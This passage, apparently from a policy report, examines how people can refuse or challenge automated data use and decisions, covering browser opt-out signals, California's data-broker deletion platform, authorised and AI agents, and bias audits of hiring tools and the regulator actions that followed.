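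There is better evidence that outside review makes insurers take appeals seriously. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Neither Medicaid managed care nor the marketplace has this rule. The inspector general has suggested that the rule leads Medicare Advantage insurers to check denials more closely at the first appeal, which could help explain why they reverse 67% of appealed denials, while insurers in the other two markets reverse 47% and 43%. The markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Closer checking at the first appeal also doesn't help patients who don't appeal.

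The value of a record depends on whether anyone uses it. KFF notes that the federal government has collected the marketplace figures for years but has not used them to oversee insurers. The records on nH Predict have had more effect. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court relied on that finding when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to 2017.

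Employers that use hiring tools have never had to publish comparable figures. From January 2027, Colorado will require companies to keep compliance records for at least three years after each decision. If those records include the outcomes of human reviews, the attorney general could look for employers whose reviewers never change a decision, and then check a sample of the rejections that nobody challenged.

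## Refusing everywhere with one action

A person ordinarily has to opt out with each company separately, just as she has to appeal each decision separately. Some laws now let her refuse many companies at once by setting her browser to refuse on every site she visits, sending one request to all the data brokers on a state register, or appointing an agent to make requests for her.

### A signal from the browser

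Global Privacy Control (GPC) is the best-known opt-out signal. When someone turns it on, her browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to the requests it sends to websites. Otherwise the browser leaves the line out, which can mean either that she accepts the sale of her data or that she hasn't decided, according to MDN's *Sec-GPC*, a reference page for web developers. Websites can publish a small file declaring that they honour the signal, and more than 385,000 had done so by August 2026, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), a review by the web's main standards body.

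An earlier signal, Do Not Track, worked similarly but failed because compliance was voluntary. GPC has legal force in some states. California requires any business that sells personal data, or shares it for targeted advertising, to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case about ignoring it, according to http.dev's *Sec-GPC*. At least four other states (Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon) also require companies to honour it. Gilbert (2026), in *What to expect when you’re expecting the Global Privacy Control*, counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws and reports that more than half require or at least recommend honouring such signals.

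Signals produce far more refusals than forms do. Amazon received about 349.5 million requests to opt out of targeted advertising in 2025, most of them from browsers with GPC already on. Paramount counted 9,456 that year. One browser can send the signal on every visit, so Amazon's figure doesn't measure how many people opted out.

### What the signal can't reach

The signal identifies a browser, and a company may not know whose browser it is. A person who wants her refusal to apply beyond that browser has to let the company identify her. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) illustrates this with two invented shoppers. Caleb visits a shop's website without logging in. The shop must stop selling the data tied to his browser, but it can't apply his refusal to his account because it doesn't know the two are connected. Noelle is logged in, so the shop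 must also apply her refusal to her account and to any offline sale of her data.

GPC also doesn't yet cover mobile apps or connected devices such as televisions, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *California Privacy Regulators Signal Increased Scrutiny of Opt-Out Preference Signals* (2026).

GPC's main limit in hiring and credit is that, under California's rules, it stops only the sale and sharing of data. An employer that scores an applicant for its own use isn't selling her data, so even if her browser sent GPC with the application, she would have to opt out of the automated decision separately. Much of the data that lenders use is exempt from the state's privacy law. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025), a study of American banks' websites, found 64 that honoured GPC and 1,252 with marketing cookies from other companies, though some of those banks may have had no duty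 to honour GPC.

Lawmakers could create a similar signal for automated decisions, but it would be less suitable there because refusing every hiring score is riskier than refusing every targeted ad.

### California's browser law

Until recently, Chrome and Safari didn't send GPC, so most people had to install an extension or change browsers to use it. California's Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires every browser to offer the setting from January 1, 2027, but doesn't require browsers to turn it on.

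The setting must also be easy for a reasonable person to find and configure, and Apple's first version may not meet that standard. Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found the checkbox in the "Advanced" tab of a test version of Apple's browser, away from Apple's own privacy features. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicted that the law would make it easier for people across the country to protect their data. But Chrome will probably show its setting only where the law requires it, according to Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*.

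California is also revising its rules on what companies must do when they receive a signal. The privacy agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, voted in August 2026 to begin and opened the formal process on December 4. CalPrivacy (2026) will take comments until January 20, 2027. Its proposal would

- name GPC in the rules as a valid signal,
- clarify how a refusal applies to profiles without a name, and to cookie syncing, in which companies match their separate identifiers for the same browser,
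- require businesses to honour the signal before they load tracking technology used to sell or share data, and
- expand what businesses must report about opt-outs.

The third change addresses a timing problem. On some sites, advertising software loads before the tool that records the visitor's choice, so her data may be sent before the site processes her refusal. GPC can avoid this because the site can read it as soon as the page starts to load. The fourth change could help researchers if, as Alston & Bird expected in August, companies have to include signals in their published counts.

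The October draft kept an exception for loyalty programmes and similar schemes that require members to agree to the sale of their data. The business may ask a member who sends the signal whether she wants to leave the programme. If she doesn't confirm, the business may ignore her signal for that programme, so the default is once again the sale of her data.

### Why the EU has no mandatory signal

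The European Commission proposed a broader system in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have required websites to accept a machine-readable yes or no from the visitor's browser, and all but smaller browser makers to provide a way to send it. Media companies would have been exempt. The member states removed the article from the position they agreed in October 2026, though Parliament could still try to restore it.

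The Commission mainly argued that one setting would reduce consent fatigue, since it could replace hundreds of cookie banners. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* examines an earlier plan, from 2017, to have browsers make users pick a privacy setting. That plan also never became law. In the Commission's consultation on it, 81.2% of citizens went further and wanted manufacturers to sell devices with protective settings already on, while 58.3% of industry respondents favoured self-regulation or co-regulation.

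Publishers and advertisers have opposed such settings since then. They argue that a website should be able to explain to its own readers why it needs advertising revenue, and that browser signals would let a few large companies, mainly Google and Apple, control everyone else's access to data. The second objection is serious because Google and Apple also sell advertising. The Commission partly addressed the opposition by exempting the media, but people would still have seen banners on news sites.

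The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and it is hard to see how a single "yes" in a browser could meet that standard for sites the person has never visited. A general "no" doesn't have to meet it, so a signal that only refuses would fit European law more easily. Even so, W3C's reviewers worried that GPC's close ties to American laws could limit its use elsewhere, and approved it as "satisfied, but with concerns".

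A signal might not remove the need for banners. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) cites research in which turning on GPC reduced the number of hard-to-remove cookies by 30% on average. Rejecting the banners as well could reduce the number by a further 32% on later visits.

### One request to every data broker

A browser signal can't reach data brokers that the person's browser never contacts. California launched the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) on January 1, 2026, to reach these brokers. Residents prove that they live in the state and enter their name, date of birth, postcode and other identifiers such as email addresses. The average request takes eight minutes, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

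The platform hashes each identifier, turning it into a scrambled code. Brokers hash their own records the same way and look for matching codes, so they don't learn the details of people they hold no data about. But the codes match only if the original details match, so a broker that has only someone's old email address won't find her if she submits only her new one.

Since August 1, registered brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days and delete the matching records, along with anything inferred from those records. A broker that reacquires a person's data must delete it again, and may not sell new data about her (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!*, 2026). This should prevent brokers that have no data on a person when she refuses from selling her data later.

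More than 500,000 people had registered by August 25 (MLex, *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers*, 2026), about 1.3% of California's roughly 39.5 million residents. By November 24, the total exceeded 600,000 (Smalley, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026), or 1.5%.

About 650 brokers are registered, so 600,000 sign-ups replace up to 390 million separate requests. At five minutes per broker, one person would need about 54 hours to contact them all, and few people would ever have done so.

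But only a small minority of people have used this easier way to refuse. The total grew by roughly 50,000 in the seven weeks to late November, or about 1,000 people a day. In February, a member of the agency's board said that reaching about a tenth of California's internet users would mean 3 million users. At the recent rate, that would take more than six years.

### Whether the brokers are deleting

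Safar's *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?* cites IAPP coverage reporting that only about 30% of brokers had begun processing requests when the agency's board met on August 6 and 7. The other 70% weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the duty began on August 1 and brokers had 45 days from then to process their first batch, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*.

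Later results are better. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), published on October 6, reports that 99% of users had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. By late November, users had obtained more than 200 deletions each on average, according to the agency's director.

These figures count deletions per user, so they don't show how many brokers comply. With 650 brokers, users could average 200 deletions even if half the brokers did nothing. Many brokers that delete nothing for a given user may have no record of that person, or hold only exempt data. Brokers also report the results themselves, and independent audits don't start until 2028.

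Brokers have a stronger reason to comply than they had with ordinary requests. The fine for failing to delete is $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored requests from 10,000 people in its database could owe $2 million a day.

Even if every broker complied fully, some data would remain. In February, 94% of requests included a phone number and 91% an email address, but only 10% included a mobile advertising ID and 3% an ID for a connected television. A broker that files location data only by advertising ID could not find most of the people who asked. Brokers may also keep public records and data that people gave them directly, and the exemptions for credit, financial and health data still apply. So DROP is more likely to remove someone from marketing lists than from the records a lender checks.

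### Agents that make the requests

California also lets people appoint an authorised agent, a person or company that makes requests for them. To opt someone out, the agent needs her signed permission. For access or deletion, the business holding her data may also ask her to prove her identity or confirm the permission herself, which leaves her with some of the work.

Consumer Reports began testing this role with volunteers in 2020 and released a free app, Permission Slip, in 2023. The app describes what data a company collects and lets the user tell Consumer Reports to send an opt-out or deletion request. The user doesn't have to find and fill in forms, but the company still has to accept the agent, find the right person and carry out the request. Paid removal services face the same difficulties.

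Companies and agents disagree about how much proof an agent should provide. A company that gets thousands of requests from one address may suspect fraud, but legitimate agents also send requests in bulk. *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights* (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026), a presentation by two CalPrivacy staff members, reports that public comments were split on how companies should verify and handle agents' requests. It proposes banning companies from blocking or limiting requests from an email or internet address unless certain conditions apply. The proposal would also ban companies from demanding unnecessary steps, such as several CAPTCHAs.

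Those changes would help AI agents too, since CAPTCHAs exist to stop software. An AI agent could fill in hundreds of forms, answer follow-up emails and keep a record of every reply. But there seems to be no published test of how often companies honour requests that AI agents file.

AI agents also create new data that people may want to opt out of sharing. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) audited 29 AI products in October 2026 for *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* and found that only 14 offered an opt-out from the sale or sharing of data for advertising. A browser can attach GPC to everything it sends, but an AI agent may pass a task to other agents that the user has never heard of. For example, an assistant might give the user's name and travel dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent.

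The researchers built prototypes that attach the user's refusal to each message between agents. In one, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites. Publishers that honoured the refusal stopped recording the agent's visits, but the AI provider's log of the agent's actions barely changed. Someone who uses an AI agent to opt out everywhere may therefore have to trust one more company with a detailed record of her activity.

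### When a platform refuses for its users

As described earlier, Lawenda found that opt-outs from AI training were far more common where a platform set them by default for its customers than where site owners had to switch them on.

The e-commerce platform Shoptet accounts for much of the opt-outs in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that a line refusing AI training had appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, apparently because of a single software update. Without Shoptet's default, the share of listed Czech sites that opt out would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, and the Slovak share from 2.94% to 0.88%.

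The share of refusals that come from platform defaults varies by country. In Poland, Hungary and Germany, it is only 15% to 20%, and files specific to one site are the most common source. The Slovak figure also depends on how researchers choose the sites. Defaults produced 71% of opt-outs on the main Slovak list but 30% in a random sample of all Slovak domains, because the list leaves out many sites that block the crawler used to compile it. A platform seems to dominate a country's refusals only if it has many customers there and refuses by default.

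### Is it still the person's choice?

Companies that receive a preset refusal have a reason to argue that it doesn't count. In 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer would send Do Not Track by default. Advertisers objected that the signal no longer expressed the user's decision, and some companies said they would ignore it. European law hasn't settled whether a preset refusal counts for AI training, so AI developers could make a similar argument about Shoptet's customers.

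*Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (Zimmeck, 2026), by one of GPC's designers, quotes Colorado's regulations, under which a tool pre-installed on a device may not send an opt-out signal by default. But if someone installs a tool marketed for opting out, installing it counts as her choice. A GPC signal from a browser such as Brave, which sends it by default, can therefore be a valid refusal, while a signal from Safari on a new iPhone would be valid only if the owner had turned the setting on.

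This is a sensible compromise, but it treats silence unequally. Leaving a preset permission unchanged doesn't show that a person agrees, any more than leaving a preset refusal unchanged shows that she wants to refuse. Only about 1% of Shoptet's shops carried a line permitting all uses. Their owners may have been happy with the default, or may never have opened the settings page.

A preset refusal is in effect a rule that a company makes for people who don't choose. It can protect far more of them than a setting they have to find, but the company can reverse it in its next update, and the company's interests may differ from theirs. For instance, a small shop might want AI systems to learn about its products.

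Lawenda suggests that platforms could instead tell owners about the default and how to change it, or ask them when they sign up. Asking gives the best evidence that a person made the decision. A browser could ask about GPC once, at installation, with neither answer preselected, much as the Commission proposed in 2017. California's law requires browsers to make the setting easy to find, but doesn't require them to ask people about it.

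## Audits of the system itself

Browser signals and deletion requests protect the people who use them, but can't show them whether a system treats people like them worse than others. An algorithm audit, which is a structured test of how a system behaves or whether its operator follows the law, can show this. It can also cover people who never refused or appealed anything.

### A pattern across people

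Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a hiring tool selects 50 from the first group and 30 from the second. A rejected applicant from the second group can't tell that anything is wrong, because the tool also rejected half of the first group. An auditor who has all 200 results can divide the lower selection rate (0.3) by the higher one (0.5) to get an impact ratio of 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact".

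A low ratio can also arise by chance, especially with few applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe the usual check, which compares the gap with the random variation to expect if the tool selected both groups at the same rate. With an overall selection rate of 0.4, the result here is

z = (0.3 − 0.5) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ −2.9

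Values of z beyond 1.96 in either direction count as statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If only ten people from each group had applied and the tool had selected five from one group and three from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but z would be about −0.9, which is not significant.

The ratio doesn't show why the gap exists. The tool may penalise something irrelevant to the job, or the second group may have included fewer qualified applicants. The ratio also doesn't show which of the 70 rejections were wrong. Nor can it show whether the tool identifies qualified applicants, because picking people at random would give a ratio close to 1. It can also make a large gap in rejection rates look small. If a tool selects 95 of 100 people from one group and 80 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.84, although the second group's rejection rate is four times as high.

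### How averages hide discrimination

An audit that combines several jobs can miss discrimination in each of them. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (quoted in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The table illustrates her example with invented numbers.

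| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues found something similar in records from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But of the positions with enough data to examine separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of the applications from Black applicants.

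In the same records, 4% of people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation for any of them, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent. Even an employer couldn't have seen this pattern, and someone rejected ten times can't tell whether ten employers judged her separately or one vendor's models kept producing the same result.

Pymetrics gave the researchers its data under an agreement that it could not veto their findings. Few vendors have allowed anything similar, so most of what is known about hiring audits comes from those that a law forces employers to publish.

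### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, it made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses a covered hiring or promotion tool must

- have an independent auditor test the tool every year,
- publish a summary of the results on its website, and
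- tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses.

The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but the law does not require ratios by age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

The notice must also explain how to ask for another selection process. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), calls this a right to opt out. But Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to offer another process unless a different law requires one, for instance because of a disability. Applicants who dislike the tool can still avoid it by not applying.

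In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The students found the search frustrating. None of the audit reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

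The study can't show that about 95% of those employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others could decide that the law didn't cover theirs. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

Suppose two employers buy the same ranking tool. One gives the score 40% of the weight and the résumé and interview 30% each. The other weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit, even though both use the same model. Nobody outside can see the weights, and 23 of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions said the law didn't apply to them.

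Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. An employer that wrongly considers itself exempt looks the same as one that uses no AI.

Employers can also decide which results the public sees. In the published audits, only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8. But staff at auditing firms told the research team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't publish the audit. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

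An employer may have reason to hide a bad result. Not publishing could cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case. If a law requires employers to publish evidence against themselves without checking whether they do, the published audits will tend to be the favourable ones.

### What the published audits contain

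*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count of 9 low ratios in 386, from a smaller set of audits, although it looks less favourable. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, so if each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, about half the reports would contain at least one.

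The more serious problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't stated their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 people from one group and 45 of 100 from another, for a ratio of 0.9, but another 60 applicants didn't state their race. If all 60 belonged to the second group, that group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 45/160 (28%), if the tool rejected them all, to 105/160 (66%), if it selected them all. The ratio could therefore be as low as 0.56.

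Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption behind this figure is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants were demographically similar to the others, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits hardly tested the tool. The rules let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of audit reports relied on it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores usually produce similar selection rates for every group, no matter how biased the real tool is.

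Even audits based on real applicants may reveal little about the employer that publishes them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Pooling permits the kind of averaging that hid the pattern in pymetrics' data.

Eightfold is among the companies with an audit under the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Kistler can't learn from such an audit where her data came from or why she got a particular score.

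### Whether the city enforces the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144 and has mostly waited for complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

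The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential problems. The low number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how well employers comply. Applicants can't see whether the law covers a tool, so they may never complain.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department promised better complaint handling and closer reviews, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints are so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but that claim is hard to assess because it has looked at so few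 employers.

The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes a new commissioner, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the commissioner's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. These changes make penalties more likely, but they don't yet show that employers have made their tools fairer.

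### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves less to the company's discretion. It requires very large platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. The European Commission designates these companies, so they can't decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover them.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bans fees that depend on the result, limits the auditor's other paid work for the platform and requires a change of auditor after ten years. The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and answer questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules, by contrast, do not specify how auditors get access to a tool or what evidence they should collect.

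But these audits test compliance with the Act, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For recommendation systems, the auditor checks whether the platform explains the main factors behind its recommendations and offers an option without profiling. The auditor also checks how the platform assesses broader risks, such as harm to children, but the Act sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

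If the auditor finds a problem, the platform has one month to explain what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any other steps it has taken. This duty is stronger than New York's because the platform must respond to a bad result and the Commission receives the reports.

Audits of feeds have had weaker results. Meta's auditors were satisfied that users could easily find the feed option that doesn't use profiling, but the choice lasted only because of the Dutch lawsuit described earlier. No published study seems to have measured how any platform's recommendations changed after one of these audits.

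### California's risk assessments and the EU AI Act

California's privacy rules require a business to do its own risk assessment before it sells personal data or uses ADMT for a significant decision, weighing the benefits against the risks to people's privacy. It has until December 31, 2027, to assess activities that began before 2026 and continue. From April 2028, it must send the privacy agency basic information about its assessments and have an executive attest to them. The agency can demand the full reports, but businesses don't have to publish them.

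These assessments apply more broadly than California's opt-out. A business that uses the hiring exception to deny an applicant's opt-out may still have to assess the tool. But the business does the assessment itself, and nothing guarantees that an outsider will check its reasoning. Colorado, by contrast, dropped its planned impact assessments.

The EU AI Act will require more. It classifies most AI systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, and Bommasani and colleagues think tools like pymetrics' would probably qualify. Developers of these systems will have to examine their data for bias, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Developers can argue that some listed systems aren't high-risk, but not if the system profiles people. An employer therefore couldn't escape these rules by giving a candidate's score slightly less weight.

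The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of most hiring and credit systems will carry out the required assessment themselves. The Act's effect will depend largely on whether national authorities inspect the records.

### Systems that changed after an audit

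The clearest measured change followed an academic audit that no law required. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how well three companies' software identified people's gender from photographs. All three programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after the companies had released new versions.

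| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |

The second audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not named. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%, higher than those of the three companies that had faced public criticism. This suggests that the publicity mattered, although nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos before. Those three companies may also have improved mainly on the kind of photographs in the test.

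An audit can also find a fault that the developer didn't know to look for. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It scored patients by predicting how much they would cost. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. The researchers worked with the developer on a version that also predicted health, which reduced this disparity by 84% in tests. This shows that a fix was possible, but not that every hospital adopted it.

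Journalists, and later an official investigation, examined how the Dutch student finance agency DUO chose whom to check for grant fraud. Its risk profile gave higher scores to younger students, vocational students and those who lived near their parents. After the journalists' reports in 2023, the government suspended the profile, and it later acknowledged that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. Few students could have shown this pattern from their own files. In November 2024, the government announced about €61 million in repayments to more than 10,000 people.

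These cases had a specific finding, a named operator and considerable publicity. There is less evidence that New York's law has led to repairs. Columbia News Service reported that some employers stopped using hiring tools even without enforcement, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for New York jobs but kept them elsewhere. That changes how applicants are treated, but nobody has shown that the recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer.

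### Who pays the auditor, and who has to fix the tool

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", sometimes when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is consistent with leniency but doesn't prove it, because employers may have withheld audits that their tools failed.

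The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. Regulators could organise AI audits in the same way, although bias is harder to recheck than factory emissions.

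The complaint that audits measure too little is also largely about current rules. Auditors could test each position separately, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, and cover more groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who write from inside an auditing firm, call New York's tests a minimum in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. But more detailed tests would need more data, and 12 applicants for a position are too few to calculate a reliable ratio for six groups.

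The lack of any duty to fix a tool is harder to defend. New York relies on applicants to avoid biased employers and on other laws to punish discrimination. But applicants rarely find the audits, and those other laws may be getting weaker. The four-fifths rule matters mainly because US law lets people challenge practices that disadvantage a group even without proof of intent. The Trump administration is attacking that protection, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), whose author used to chair the federal agency that enforces it.

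A law could require employers to send every audit to a regulator and, if the ratio is low, to investigate or stop using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public collection of all audits, which would at least make it harder to remove a bad one quietly. Automatically banning every tool with a ratio below 0.8 would go too far, because a low ratio can arise by chance or reflect real differences in qualifications. Such a ban could also tempt developers to adjust scores just enough to pass.

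### How audits do on the four tests

Audits can reach far more people than opt-outs. The analysis of pymetrics covered 3.4 million applicants, none of whom had to request it. But New York's audits reach few people in practice. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Several prominent audits have a good record of changing behaviour, but the routine ones that laws require have a poor record.

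Audits do best on the third test. When Microsoft improved its software, darker-skinned women benefited whether or not they had heard of the audit, and the Dutch repayments weren't limited to students who had gone to court. But an audit usually helps people as members of a group. If a tool misjudges someone for an unusual reason, such as a rare career history, the group's average may never reveal the error.

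Audits don't take up people's time, but they may require people's sensitive data. In the pymetrics records, race was missing for about 60% of applicants, and the researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Applicants have good reasons not to tell an employer their race, but each one who withholds it makes discrimination against her own group harder to detect. An independent auditor could collect this information and keep it from the employer, so that applicants wouldn't have to give up privacy for a reliable audit.

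## Regulators and group lawsuits

A regulator or a court can make a company repair a biased hiring tool, which an auditor who finds the bias usually can't do. It can also ban a use of AI outright or order a company to delete data and the models built from it. Such an order changes how a system treats everyone, including people who have never heard of it.

Regulators can order a company to delete an entire model. This avoids the problem, described earlier, that engineers can't remove one person's data from a trained model, because nobody has to work out what each person's data contributed. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled those users.

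### Two systems that had to stop

Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition software that compared shoppers' faces with a database of suspected shoplifters and alerted staff to matches. According to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, staff recorded thousands of false matches, and Rite Aid used the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where white people weren't the largest group. Rite Aid didn't tell shoppers about the system, so they could hardly refuse it.

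The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the accuracy of its facial recognition system, properly trained its staff or considered whether errors would affect some races more than others, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. In a December 2023 settlement, the company accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition and had to delete the photos and any algorithms developed from them. The order also created some individual rights, because it required the company, if it used another biometric system, to notify people it added to the database and answer their complaints in writing.

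The ban changed little at Rite Aid itself. The company had stopped using the system three years earlier, when Reuters reported on it, and had gone bankrupt two months before the settlement (Fortune, 2023). It closed its last stores in October 2025, with about three years of the ban left. Other retailers learned what the FTC expected, but nobody seems to have measured how many changed their practices.

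A Dutch lawsuit ended a system that was still in operation. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined government records to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, sometimes across whole neighbourhoods. The government kept its risk model secret. In 2018, six non-governmental organisations formed a coalition to sue, according to IAPP's *Digital Welfare Fraud Detection and the Dutch SyRI Judgment*. On February 5, 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, according to the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. The court found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified.

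The government did not appeal. Some cities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, according to *SyRI risk profiling* by Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued. The judgment protected everyone SyRI might have screened without requiring any of them to object.

But the ruling struck down only one law and did not end the practice of scoring people for fraud. The student finance agency DUO kept using its discriminatory risk profile until journalists exposed it three years later. In 2024, the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data to detect fraud and crime, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

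### Repairing opt-outs in California

Most of California's privacy enforcement has the more modest aim of making opt-outs work. In February 2026, Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million over its streaming services, then the largest penalty under the state's privacy law. The attorney general alleged that none of Disney's three opt-out methods fully worked. A switch in the settings covered only one service and often only one device. A web form stopped Disney's own advertising platform from sharing data, but not other companies' trackers. An opt-out signal from a browser covered only the device that sent it, even if the customer was logged in.

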